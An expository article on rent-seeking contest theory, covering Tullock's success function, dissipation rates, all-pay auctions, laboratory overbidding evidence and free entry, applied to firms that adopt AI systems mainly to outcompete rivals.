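# Rent-Seeking Contests and AI Delegation

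## Contests for a fixed prize and how AI adoption fits them

In economics, contest theory studies rivals who each spend resources to win a prize, when the losers do not get their spending back. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, groups wars, election campaigns, lawsuits and sibling rivalry together as conflicts of the same kind. The theory grew out of work in the 1960s and 1970s on firms that spend money to obtain government favours. It is relevant to AI when a firm or state adopts an AI system mainly to get ahead of a rival.

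Suppose two firms are bidding for one contract, worth 100 to the winner after the cost of doing the work. Each spends 10 on preparing its bid. They are equally good at it, so each has an even chance of winning and an expected profit of 40 (50 minus 10). One firm then spends another 10 on an AI system that drafts proposals faster, which raises its chance of winning to two in three. Its expected profit rises to 46.7 (66.7 minus 20), while the other firm's falls to 23.3 (33.3 minus 10). The second firm therefore buys the same system. The chances return to even, and each firm now has an expected profit of 30 (50 minus 20).

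Neither firm made a mistake. The first did better by buying (46.7 against 40), and the second did better by matching it (30 against 23.3). But the contract is still worth 100, and the buyer still gets one job done. Together, the firms have spent 20 more competing over which of them does it.

### Rent seeking

The 100 in this example is a rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. The winner's staff and machines would have done the work for its cost alone, so the 100 is extra. Monopoly profit is the textbook case, and economists used to think it fairly harmless. When a monopolist raises its price, some customers stop buying, and society loses the value of those sales. The customers who keep buying pay more, but their loss is the monopolist's gain. Economists therefore counted only the lost sales as a cost to society, which Arnold Harberger estimated in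 1954 at 0.1 percent of the gross national product of the United States, as Charles Rowley recounts in his introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005).

The economist Gordon Tullock felt sure that this number was too low, and in 1967 he published an explanation based on the money customers hand over. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) described a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 if it first spent $99 on forcing out its competitors. The firm would spend the $99, and its books would show a profit of only $1. Tullock compared this with theft. The stolen money still exists, but the thief's time and tools and the victim's spending on protection produce nothing. Three journals had rejected the 1967 paper, two on the grounds that it was wrong and one on the grounds that its ideas were already well known.

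Anne Krueger, who did not know of Tullock's paper, reached the same idea in 1974 and named it "rent seeking". Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* includes India's import licences as one example. The government limited imports of the materials that factories needed and allocated licences in proportion to each firm's capacity. A firm with idle machines could therefore gain by installing more, since a bigger plant brought it a larger share of a fixed number of licences.

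Krueger estimated the rents from controls of this kind at 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and the rents from import licences alone at about 15 percent of Turkey's gross national product in 1968. These figures measure the prizes, although later writers often repeat them as amounts wasted, as *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012) does. Krueger inferred the spending from the prizes, using a model in which people seek licences until doing so pays no better than farming. Her inference was conditional on people actually competing for the rents.

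Richard Posner made the same inference for American monopolies. In his model, from *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), firms keep spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar to the expected value of the monopoly, and on average they earn nothing from the pursuit. Ten firms with equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million would spend $100,000 each, so their total spending would equal the prize. The winner looks very profitable because it paid only a tenth of what it got, and hardly anyone notices the nine failed attempts. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, found this dollar-for-dollar result in all three of the founding papers, and Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, describe it as an assumption those papers made.

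Tullock came to doubt that rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth. In his 1980 chapter *Efficient Rent Seeking*, he pointed out that average cost and marginal cost can differ. A firm stops spending when its last dollar brings back only a dollar, but its earlier dollars may have brought back two or three each. In that case, the firm keeps a surplus and the rivals' total spending is less than the prize. Calculating the gap requires an exact rule for how spending affects the chances of winning.

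### The parts of a contest

V is the value of the prize, and n is the number of rivals competing for it. Effort is whatever improves a rival's chance of winning. Rival *i* chooses an amount of effort xᵢ at a cost of c per unit and wins with probability pᵢ, so its expected payoff is pᵢV − cxᵢ. In the opening example, V is 100, n is 2 and c is 1.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no rival can gain by changing only its own. The two firms spending 10 each were not in equilibrium, because either could gain if it alone raised its spending to 20. A rival may choose a single level of effort or a mixed strategy, in which it picks its effort at random with stated probabilities.

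The dissipation rate is the rivals' total expected spending divided by the prize. In the example, it was 0.2 before anybody bought AI and 0.4 afterwards. Dissipation is partial when the rate is below one and full when it equals one. Above one, the rivals over-dissipate, which means their total expected spending exceeds the value of the prize.

A contest success function is the rule that turns everyone's effort into each rival's chance. Tullock proposed the standard one in 1980:

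pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

Each rival's chance of winning is its effort raised to the power r, divided by the sum of all rivals' efforts, each raised to the same power. If nobody makes any effort, all have equal chances. The exponent r, the decisiveness of the contest, sets how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. When r is 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of effort counts as one ticket. The opening example has r equal to 1, so the firm with an effort of 20 against 10 had a two-in-three chance of winning. The table keeps those efforts and the prize of 100 and changes only r. Its last column shows how much a firm adds to its expected winnings by raising its effort from 10 to 20 while its rival stays at 10.

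| r | Chance of the firm spending 20 | Chance of the firm spending 10 | Gain from going from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 41.4% | 8.6 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 30.0 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 49.9 |

The step costs 10 in every row. At r = 0.5 it returns less than it costs, so the firm would leave the AI system alone. At r = 2 it returns three times its cost. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort is certain to win and every contestant pays for its own effort, including those who lose.

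*The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) gives two reasons why the highest effort might not win a political favour. The politician may care about things other than the bids, or may be unable to tell the bids apart very well. In either case, r depends largely on how the politician chooses the winner, and the rivals may have little influence over it.

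Under Tullock's rule, each rival's chance of winning also depends only on the ratio of efforts, and the whole argument about AI relies on this property. A firm spending 20 against a rival's 10 has the same chance as one spending 200 against 100, so if all rivals increase their effort by the same proportion, their chances don't change. Most work on rent seeking uses a ratio rule, but Hirshleifer also studied rules that depend on the difference between efforts. Under such a rule, a lead of 20 over 10 counts the same as a lead of 110 over 100. Adding the same amount to both efforts still leaves the chances unchanged, but doubling both helps whoever was ahead.

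Hirshleifer notes that pᵢ can be either a rival's chance of winning the whole prize or its share of the prize. The two are equivalent for rivals who care only about their average payoff. Hillman and Long add that a risk-averse rival will prefer a certain half of the prize to an even chance at all of it, which may matter to a small firm competing for one big contract.

### AI adoption as effort

The two bidders compete for a contract. Firms that sell to the same customers compete for the profit in a market, and pᵢ is more naturally a firm's market share. Two states may compete for a military advantage, which is the closest of these prizes to being fixed by definition, since one side cannot pull ahead without the other falling behind. Commercial prizes may well grow when everybody adopts AI, but they are held fixed in the arithmetic here.

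Effort takes more varied forms. The cost of computing power is easy to measure because firms are billed for it. Speed also costs money, and haste causes errors. Another form is AI delegation, which means letting an AI system take decisions or actions that people previously took or checked. A firm that lets its system send quotations or change prices without asking anyone has more autonomy in its operations and reacts sooner. Much of the gain comes from omitting human review, in which people check an AI system's decision before it takes effect. Omitting review counts as effort if it raises the chance of winning, even though no one bills the firm for it. Its cost is the expected damage from mistakes a reviewer would have caught, minus the reviewer's wages, and a firm can win several contracts before any of that damage appears.

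Contest spending should include only what a loser cannot recover. A firm that rents computing power for a single bid loses the whole rental fee if the bid fails, but a firm that buys servers loses much less if it then puts them to other work. A model that counts the full price of those servers as contest spending will overstate the total.

Decisiveness (r) varies a good deal between these settings. It is low when a buyer has worked with both firms for years and decides half on trust, and high when the buyer must take the cheapest bid that meets the specification. In a market where the first valid order takes the trade, a tiny lead in speed is enough to win, so the contest is close to an all-pay auction. AI on the buyer's side could also change r. If a purchasing department replaces a committee with automated scoring, and the scores follow effort more closely than the committee did, r goes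 up.

The effort of Krueger's importers looked like ordinary investment, and a visitor who saw the new factories might have taken them for a sign of growth. Buying AI capacity can be ambiguous in the same way, because the same servers and software may produce more of what customers want or may only move a fixed amount of business from one firm to another.

### Dissipation and social waste

Dissipation counts only what the rivals themselves spend, while social waste counts the real resources used or harm done, across everyone, without creating value for anyone. Either can be larger than the other.

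After both firms buy the AI system, they have spent 40 in total, so the dissipation rate is 0.4. Half of the 40 paid for staff time, and the other 20 went to the suppliers of the AI system and through them to a chip maker. Suppose the suppliers used up 12 in labour, electricity and materials and kept 8 as profit. The 8 is a cost to the bidders but a transfer for society, so the resources lost are worth 32. If the clearer proposals also saved the buyer's staff work worth 5, the waste falls to 27. If the firms then skip review and errors in their drafts cost outsiders 20, waste rises to 47, which is more than the firms spent. The dissipation rate is still 0.4 because the outsiders' losses appear in neither firm's accounts.

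Subtracting these benefits is standard practice. In Tollison's example, a lobbyist buys a regulator dinner, and the dinner's value to the regulator must be subtracted from the social cost. Posner also accounts for gains to suppliers. When the resources used to compete for the prize are specialised and their price rises with demand, part of the spending becomes rent for their suppliers, so the social cost is smaller than the private cost. Advanced chips seem to fit that description.

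Such transfers may still lead to waste. Tollison holds that a bribe is strictly a transfer and so not a cost of rent seeking. Posner and Krueger both argue that well-paid corruption draws people into competing for the posts where bribes are paid, which uses up real resources. By the same reasoning, a chip maker's profit is itself a prize, and if other firms spend heavily to capture it, some of the 8 in the example becomes waste. Unlike competition for corrupt posts, however, a rival's entry into the chip market may also produce better chips.

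Tullock would not have called any of this rent seeking. In *The Rent-Seeking Society* he wanted to keep the term for the pursuit of government privileges that make society poorer. He conceded that soap advertisements partly cancel each other out and that patent races duplicate research, but he saw no way to weigh the costs of competition against its gains. In one of his examples, three companies race for a patent worth $1 million. The winner spends $1 million and the losers spend $800,000 each, so together they spend $2.6 million on a $1 million prize. Companies that expected this would wait until the research became cheaper, but then the invention might arrive too late. Tollison goes further and thinks that private competition usually improves output or somebody's welfare in some respect.

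Their objection is valid but limited. Tullock's formula relates effort to the chances of winning and does not measure whether the effort benefited anyone else. A high dissipation rate among firms adopting AI would show that the adopters had competed away their own gains. Judging the spending wasteful would also require knowing what their customers, their suppliers and everyone else gained from it.

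## How much of the prize rivals spend

When the two firms bidding for the contract worth 100 each spend 20, another unit of spending adds about 1.2 to a firm's expected winnings, so each has a reason to spend more. The return shrinks as their spending rises, and at 25 each, another unit adds only as much as it costs. Together they then spend 50, half the value of the prize. Each expects a profit of 25, compared with 40 when both spent 10.

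### The equilibrium under Tullock's rule

The same reasoning gives the equilibrium for any number of equal rivals. Suppose that all the others choose an effort of x, and consider one rival who chooses y. Its expected payoff is

V · yʳ / (yʳ + (n − 1)xʳ) − cy

The rival stops raising y where the last unit of effort only just pays for itself. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives

V · r(n − 1)yʳ⁻¹xʳ / (yʳ + (n − 1)xʳ)² = c

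The rivals are identical, so in a symmetric equilibrium y equals x. The left side then simplifies to r(n − 1)V / (n²x), and rearranging gives

cx = r(n − 1)V / n²

Each rival spends r(n − 1)V/n². Multiplying by n and dividing by V gives the dissipation rate, r(n − 1)/n. The table applies both formulas to a prize of 100.

| Rivals (n) | r | Spending per rival | Dissipation rate | Expected profit per rival |
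|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.25 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.40 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 1.00 | 0 |

As the number of rivals grows, each one spends less but total spending rises. At r = 1, n rivals together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize. This share approaches one as n grows, so the dollar-for-dollar result of Krueger and Posner is roughly right for a lottery with many rivals. Posner's ten firms pursuing a $1 million monopoly would spend $90,000 each instead of $100,000. At r = 0.5, however, the total never reaches half the prize, no matter how many compete.

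In this table, decisiveness matters more than the number of rivals. Two rivals at r = 2 together spend the full value of the prize, slightly more than ten rivals spend at r = 1.

### Tullock's claim of over-dissipation

With two rivals, an r of 3 and a prize of 100, the formula has each rival spend 75, for a total of 150. Tullock's 1980 chapter included tables with totals that also exceeded the prize, and he took them seriously. According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* (Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, 1999), he later wrote that he had astonished himself, and that the *Journal of Political Economy* had rejected the paper on the grounds that a competitive market could not possibly produce such results.

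A firm that spends 75 has expected winnings of 50, so it loses 25 on average. Spending 70 or 80 is slightly worse, with an average loss of about 25.2 either way, which is why the derivative is zero at 75. But a zero derivative identifies the best choice only among nearby ones. The firm would prefer to spend nothing, since it would then lose nothing.

For n rivals, the formula gives each an expected payoff of V/n − r(n − 1)V/n². This is negative when r exceeds n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals, 1.25 for five and 1.11 for ten. At this limit, the dissipation rate is one. Above it, the formula would give total spending greater than the prize, but it no longer describes an equilibrium.

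Hillman and Samet (1987) note in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* that Tullock saw these totals were inconsistent with an equilibrium. It was less clear what would happen instead. If one of the two firms drops out, the other can win with almost no spending. The first then has a reason to return and spend slightly more, so no fixed pair of amounts is stable.

In 1994 Baye, Kovenock and de Vries showed that a mixed-strategy equilibrium exists, and that the rivals' total expected spending cannot exceed the prize, V, in any equilibrium. A rival can guarantee a payoff of at least zero by spending nothing, so in equilibrium every rival's expected payoff must be at least zero. The chances of winning sum to one, so the expected payoffs sum to V minus the rivals' total expected spending. That sum cannot be negative, so total expected spending is at most V.

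This argument holds for any r and any number of rivals, whether or not they are equal, and does not depend on Tullock's formula. It assumes that each rival values the prize at V, judges its own chances correctly and can safely stay out of the contest. The last assumption fails if the others' conduct can harm a rival that spends nothing.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries also found that when r is above 2, two rivals in the symmetric equilibrium together spend the full value of the prize on average, if they can spend any amount. If they must bid in steps, such as whole dollars, they may keep a little of it. For two rivals, then, the dissipation rate rises in proportion to r until r reaches 2 and stays at one after that.

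### When the highest effort always wins

Hillman and Samet studied the limiting case, the all-pay auction. If our two firms both spend 40, either could turn an even chance of winning into a certainty by spending 41. If one spends 40 and the other 30, the firm spending 30 is sure to lose and should spend nothing. The firm spending 40 should then cut its bid to almost nothing, which lets the other overtake it with a small bid. The bids never settle, so a firm that wants a chance of winning has to choose its bid unpredictably.

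To find how a rival should randomise, let F(x) be the probability that it spends no more than x. A rival who spends x wins if all n − 1 others spend less, which happens with probability F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, so its expected payoff is F(x)ⁿ⁻¹V − x. A rival will mix between different amounts only if they all pay equally well. Spending nothing pays zero, so every amount in use must pay zero, and solving for F gives

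F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n − 1)), for x between 0 and V

With two firms, this means each picks an amount between 0 and 100 at random, with every amount equally likely. A firm that spends 30 wins 30 percent of the time, so its expected winnings are also 30. Expected winnings equal spending at every other amount too. On average each firm spends 50, so together they spend the full value of the prize.

Adding rivals changes the pattern of bids but not the average total. Under this mixed strategy, each rival spends V/n on average, so n rivals together spend an average of V. With ten rivals and a prize of 100, half of all bids are below 0.2 and about one in fourteen is above 50.

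Hillman and Samet also found equilibria in which some rivals stay out. At least two must remain active, and their combined spending still equals the value of the prize on average.

The result answered critics of the early estimates of Krueger and Posner, who had pointed out that connections or special knowledge often limit a contest to a few participants, so economists could not assume that competition would use up the rent. In an all-pay auction, two participants are enough to use it up on average. Where a tiny lead in speed decides who gets a trade, keeping the number of firms small would therefore not reduce their total spending on average.

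Risk aversion lowers total spending. In the equilibrium above, a rival accepts a gamble with an average payoff of zero, which a risk-averse person would turn down. Hillman and Samet proved that risk-averse rivals together spend less than the prize on average, however many take part.

A minimum outlay has a similar effect, but for a different reason. Suppose a bid must be at least 20 to count. Each of two firms then spends nothing with probability 0.2, and otherwise spends between 20 and 100. Their expected total is 96. The expected value of the prize awarded is also 96, because there is a 4 percent chance that neither firm bids and nobody gets the prize. With ten firms, the expected total falls to about 83, and it approaches 80, the prize minus the minimum outlay, as the number of firms grows.

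A war of attrition rewards persistence instead of a single large bid. Rivals keep spending until all but one give up, so the winner spends only as much as the last rival to quit. Hillman and Samet report that equal rivals again together spend the full value of the prize on average. But a single rival can spend more than the prize is worth, which never happens in the all-pay auction.

### Spending above the prize in a single contest

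Total spending varies a good deal around its average. In equilibrium, two firms competing for a prize of 100 each pick an amount between 0 and 100 at random, so one might spend 70 and the other 60, for a total of 130. Baye and colleagues calculated in their 1999 article that total spending exceeds the prize in exactly half of all two-rival auctions, and that this share approaches about 44 percent as the number of rivals grows without limit.

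A single case of excessive spending is therefore weak evidence that anyone miscalculated. Tullock's patent race, in which three companies together spend $2.6 million pursuing $1 million, could be one of these outcomes, since no company spent more than the prize. It could not be the average outcome if the companies calculated correctly. People also write more about expensive races, so famous examples will make over-dissipation look more common than it is.

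### Free entry

So far the number of rivals has been fixed, but when r is 1, each rival expects a profit of V/n², which may attract other firms. Suppose it costs 4 to enter the contest, perhaps to connect an AI system to a firm's records so that it can draft bids. Four firms competing for 100 would each earn 6.25 before this cost. If a fifth joins, each firm earns 4, which just covers the cost of entry. Together the five firms spend 80 on competing and 20 on entering, which is the whole prize.

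A lower entry cost attracts more firms but leads to the same result. If entry costs 1, ten firms enter, and they spend 90 on competing and 10 on entry. A small surplus may remain because the number of firms must be a whole number. For example, if entry costs 5, only four firms enter, and they spend 95 in total.

Low decisiveness gives much less protection when firms can choose whether to enter than when the number of rivals is fixed. At r = 0.5 and an entry cost of 1, fifty firms can profitably enter. They spend 49 on competing and 50 on entering, for a total of 99. A buyer who chose partly at random to discourage expensive bids would get cheap bids from far too many bidders.

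The economist William Corcoran had earlier argued that, without a separate entry cost, rivals would keep arriving until the expected payoff was no better than they could get elsewhere, and that their total spending would then be the same whatever the value of r. Higgins and colleagues pointed out that this is true only if r is between 1 and 2. At r = 1.5, for example, three rivals each expect to earn exactly zero. At r = 1 or below, every rival expects to earn something however many there are, so without an entry cost rivals would keep arriving indefinitely.

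Both versions assume that firms can see how many others are competing before they commit. Higgins and colleagues instead let a fixed pool of potential rivals decide simultaneously, each entering with some probability. Suppose there are two firms, with an r of 1 and an entry cost of 30. A firm that enters alone wins 100 without further effort and makes a profit of 70. If both enter, each earns 25 from the contest but loses 5 after paying the entry cost. They are indifferent between entering and staying out when each enters with a probability of about 93 percent. Expected spending is then 99.6, including 56 on entry. This equals the expected value of the prize, which is slightly below 100 because occasionally neither firm enters.

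This model still requires every firm to know how many potential entrants there are and how likely the others are to enter. Higgins and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty, citing the economist Frank Knight's example of the California gold rush, where too much money went into prospecting because no one could tell how many others would stake claims. Firms that all begin using a new technology within a few months may know as little about one another's plans. Their total spending could then exceed the prize, or fall short of it if each firm expects more rivals than actually enter.

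### What people spend in laboratories

Effort in real contests is hard to observe, so most of the evidence on spending comes from experiments. Millner and Pratt ran the first test of Tullock's lottery in 1989. They paired subjects, changed the pairs from round to round, and offered a prize of $8. In equilibrium each subject would spend $2, for a dissipation rate of 50 percent. Subjects actually spent $2.24 each on average, so a pair together spent 56 percent of the prize.

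They also tested an r of 3, where the subjects spent 84 percent of the prize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries put the correct benchmark at between 97.5 and 100 percent, given the steps in which subjects could bid. Tullock's formula gives 150 percent, but it does not apply at r = 3, and using it made the shortfall look far larger than it was. Baye and colleagues quote Tullock as explaining such results, from experiments with MBA students, by saying that "these people do not understand the game".

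Later experiments found much higher spending in the lottery. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 of them and found that subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount in 28. The median excess was 72 percent, and the excess ranged from 10 to 256 percent across the 28 studies. With two rivals, an excess of 72 percent raises the dissipation rate from the theoretical 50 percent to 86 percent. With four rivals, it raises the rate from 75 to 129 percent, so subjects lose money on average, as they did in several of the studies.

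The number of rivals makes a large difference to how much of the prize they spend. Lim, Matros and Turocy offered a prize of 1,000 to groups of two, four and nine. Anderson and Stafford offered a prize of 5 to groups of two to ten, whose members played only once. The table shows dissipation rates calculated from the average spending that Sheremeta lists for both studies.

| Experiment | Rivals | Rate in equilibrium | Rate in the laboratory |
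|---|---|---|---|
| Millner and Pratt | 2 | 50% | 56% |
| Lim, Matros and Turocy | 2 | 50% | 65% |
| Lim, Matros and Turocy | 4 | 75% | 121% |
| Lim, Matros and Turocy | 9 | 89% | 293% |
| Anderson and Stafford | 2 | 50% | 97% |
| Anderson and Stafford | 10 | 90% | 266% |

In equilibrium, each person in a group of nine spends much less than each person in a pair, but Lim, Matros and Turocy's subjects spent about the same in both (326 and 325). They seem to have responded to the prize and hardly at all to the number of competitors.

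These averages far above the prize are consistent with the 1994 proof, because any of these subjects could have spent nothing and kept their money. They show that people sometimes fail to take that option. Tullock was wrong about over-dissipation in equilibrium, but it was common among real players at r = 1, where his own formula rules it out.

#### Why subjects overspend

One likely cause of overspending is error. Sheremeta tested this by varying how much subjects could spend. Four rivals competed for a prize of 120, so each would spend 22.5 in equilibrium. Those who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. Random choices would average 30 and 20, so the results look much like guessing. The only two studies in the survey without significant overspending also gave subjects little money relative to the prize. But Sheremeta cautions that subjects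 with more money may also spend more because they are richer.

In a two-player lottery with a prize of 100, a player can never sensibly spend more than 25, whatever they expect the rival to spend. Wrong guesses about the rival therefore cannot explain why pairs overspend. A subject who spends 40 must be making some other mistake or want something besides the money.

Some subjects apparently value winning itself. In another of Sheremeta's experiments, subjects who had competed for a prize of 120 could then bid for a prize of zero, and more than 40 percent spent money on it. Those who spent more on the empty prize had also tended to spend more on the real one, with a correlation of 0.31. But subjects may have bid because they thought the experimenter expected it, and those who were confused about the first contest were probably confused about the second. The pleasure of winning would also have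 to be worth 72 percent of the prize to explain the median excess by itself, because in the standard model it is added to V.

A related motive is wanting to finish ahead of the others. Mago and colleagues, whose experiment Sheremeta reviews, estimated that 67 percent of their subjects cared about how their earnings compared with those of the rest of the group. Distorted views of probability are a less promising explanation. People tend to overrate small chances and underrate larger ones, which would make them spend slightly more than the equilibrium amount in a group of fifteen but only about half of it in a pair.

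Overspending also costs a rival little if the others don't do it. With four rivals and a prize of 100, each spends 18.75 in equilibrium and expects a profit of 6.25. A rival who alone doubles its spending still earns 2.50 on average, and the difference is hard to notice because wins and losses vary by chance. If all four double their spending, each loses 12.50 on average.

Subjects do better when the contest is easier to understand. When Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2019), in *That's the ticket*, presented the same contest as an ordinary raffle, subjects started with lower bids and moved more quickly towards the choices that would earn them most. Dividing the prize in proportion to effort, instead of giving all of it to one winner, also brings spending closer to equilibrium in the experiments that Sheremeta reviews. Some excess remains, and Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent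 dissipation in share contests*, cite an experiment on shared prizes in which it was about 30 percent. For firms competing over market shares, that figure is probably a better guide than the median of 72 percent.

#### How far the results carry over

Chowdhury and Marini (2023) reanalysed the same 30 studies in a paper also called *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*. They confirmed that overspending rises by about 20 percentage points with each added rival. It also rises with the money available until that reaches about 1.4 times the prize, then falls. In their extended model, people who played only once overspent by about 45 percentage points more than people who played repeatedly against changing opponents. Sheremeta's original analysis had found no significant difference between these groups. Chowdhury and Marini warn that their data do not meet the usual standards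 for a meta-analysis, and all the experiments took place in five Western countries.

If experience does reduce overspending, established firms should overspend less than these subjects because they compete repeatedly. They also risk their own money, and Price and Sheremeta found that laboratory subjects spend less when they have earned their stake than when the experimenter gives it to them. However, a firm deciding how much to spend on its first AI system has less experience to go on and may have trouble telling how much the system improves its chances.

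Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, modelled rivals who overestimate how much their own effort affects the outcome. In the model, rivals spend more when their overconfidence is mild relative to the number of rivals, and their total spending can exceed the prize. When their overconfidence is strong, they spend less because they think they need less effort to win. More rivals enter in both cases.

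The theory predicts whether spending will rise or fall better than it predicts how much rivals will spend. In *Experimental Research on Contests*, Sheremeta (2018) concluded that most of the theory's predictions about what raises or lowers effort are borne out in the laboratory, despite the overspending. The r(n − 1)/n formula is therefore more useful for comparing two contests than for forecasting spending in either one.

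Outside the laboratory, the puzzle is instead why lobbyists spend so little compared with the value of the favours they win. Tullock noticed this, and economists now call it the Tullock paradox. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) offers one explanation for both the high spending in the laboratory and the low spending outside it. In its model, each additional dollar of winnings matters less to a rival than the one before, while a dollar of cost always matters the same. If the value of winnings grows with their square root, for example, a prize four times as large attracts only twice the spending, so the dissipation rate halves. Rivals could then spend more than a small laboratory prize is worth, but much less than a large political prize is worth. The assumption seems plausible for a manager who wants the prestige of a big contract, but less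 so for the firm's owners, who value a dollar of revenue from the contract the same as a dollar saved on the bid.

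## Why cheaper effort leaves rivals no better off

AI reduces the cost of much of the effort in a contest, such as drafting bids, writing code and analysing a market. If a firm's rivals get the same saving and Tullock's rule applies, the firm will keep none of it as profit.

### A cost cut that everyone shares

Suppose the two firms competing for the contract worth 100 pay 4 for each unit of effort, and r is 1. In equilibrium each spends 25, which buys 6.25 units. AI then cuts the price of a unit to 1 for both. The formula for equilibrium spending, r(n − 1)V/n², does not include the unit cost c, so each firm still spends 25, which now buys 25 units. Each firm makes four times as much effort but still has a 50% chance of winning and an expected profit of 25.

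The result does not depend on that formula. Let sᵢ be the money that rival *i* spends, so that sᵢ = cxᵢ. Replacing each xᵢ in Tullock's rule with sᵢ/c puts the same factor in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. It cancels, which leaves

pᵢ = sᵢʳ / (s₁ʳ + s₂ʳ + … + sₙʳ)

The expected payoff, pᵢV − sᵢ, doesn't contain c, so rivals deciding how much money to spend face the same choices whether effort is cheap or expensive. This is true at any r, and also in an all-pay auction, where rivals choose their spending at random. Likewise, if the price of computing power doubles for both firms, they buy half as much and are no worse off. Dickson and colleagues found that the dissipation rate also doesn't depend on c when each extra dollar of winnings matters less to a rival than the one before.

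Models of particular markets give similar results. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) treats the market for pre-doctoral research assistants as a tournament. Each assistant has a reason to adopt AI, but when all do, they have to work harder just to keep their relative standing, and competition eliminates the gains. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) describes a "Red Queen" equilibrium in which financial institutions keep investing more in AI while their excess returns, after costs, stay at zero. An institution that stops upgrading falls behind. The model produces this outcome only if managers worry enough about their careers.

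#### Where the result fails

The cancellation requires that the chances of winning depend only on the ratio of efforts. It fails if a rival has a head start, meaning some chance of winning without effort. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2026) derives a version of Tullock's rule that replaces xᵢʳ with bᵢ + aᵢxᵢʳ, where bᵢ is the head start and aᵢ is the weight given to the rival's effort. In one example, three contestants each have a head start of 1 and make efforts of 2, 1 and 0. The first has a one-in-two chance of winning, which rises to five in nine if all of them double their efforts.

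Suppose the buyer has worked with one of our two firms before, which gives that firm a head start worth 5 units of effort. When a unit costs 4, the firm buys only 1.25 units to match its rival's 6.25. It spends 5 and earns 45, while the rival spends 25 and earns 25. When a unit costs 1, the rival buys 25 units, so the established firm has to buy 20, and its profit falls to 30. The head start now saves it only 5, down from 20, because the same effort costs less to buy. If both firms had this head start, cheaper effort would cut each firm's profit from 45 to 30.

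A shared cost cut also does harm when success depends on differences in effort rather than ratios. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models authors who polish their papers to get them into a journal that accepts a fixed share of submissions. Each unit of polish adds the same amount to a paper's expected score, however polished the other papers are. Authors therefore keep polishing until the cost of another unit reaches a fixed level. If the cost of polishing rises with the square of the amount, halving that cost makes every author polish twice as much and spend twice as much on it, while the journal still accepts the same share of papers.

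AI can reduce contestants' effort in the same contest when the judges use it. In Hakobyan's model, reviewers who would have declined an invitation accept it once AI can write a plausible report for them. These reviewers don't read the paper, so polishing it improves its chances less, and authors do less of it. Authors gain because they save effort, but editors learn less about which papers are good.

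AI may also attract more rivals by making it easier to enter. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) reports that applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose by 60.4 percent in a year. Easier applications could explain this rise, but so could a shortage of other funding.

### Why each firm adopts

If a shared cost cut brings no benefit, the firms might be expected to ignore the technology. To see why they don't, suppose that r is 1 and that each firm can either keep a unit cost of 4 or adopt AI and pay 1. When their costs are c₁ and c₂, the first firm's last unit of effort pays for itself where

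V · x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₁

and the second firm's where

V · x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₂

Dividing one equation by the other gives c₁x₁ = c₂x₂, so the two firms spend the same amount even though their costs per unit of effort differ. The first firm's chance of winning is c₂/(c₁ + c₂), and its expected profit is V times the square of that chance.

A lone adopter therefore wins with probability 4/5 and expects 0.64V, while its rival expects 0.04V. If both adopt, or neither does, each expects 0.25V. Adoption also costs a fee, K, for things like installation and retraining. The table shows one firm's expected profit.

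| This firm | Its rival does not adopt | Its rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts | 0.64V − K | 0.25V − K |
| Does not adopt | 0.25V | 0.04V |

Adopting raises a firm's payoff, before the fee K, by 0.39V if its rival does not adopt and by 0.21V if its rival does. When K is below 0.21V, each firm therefore does better by adopting, whatever the other does. Both adopt, and each ends up worse off by K than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if neither had made it.

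When K is between 0.21V and 0.39V, a firm gains from adopting only if its rival has not adopted, so exactly one firm adopts. It could be either firm, but if they decide in turn, the first adopts and the second does not. When K is above 0.39V, neither adopts.

With a prize of 100, the two firms together earn 50 before AI is available. At a fee of 30, one firm adopts AI and earns 34 while the other earns 4, for a total of 38. At a fee of 20, both adopt and earn 5 each, for a total of 10. The lower fee leaves them much worse off together because the second firm now pays it too. Further cuts in the fee raise their earnings, but the total returns to 50 only when adoption is free. At any positive fee low enough for at least one firm to adopt, the two firms together earn less than they did before AI.

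If the firms decide at the same time and cannot coordinate, the intermediate range of fees is even worse for them. At a fee of 30, there is also an equilibrium in which each firm adopts with probability one half and has an expected payoff of only 14.5. In this equilibrium, both firms pay the fee a quarter of the time and gain no advantage from it.

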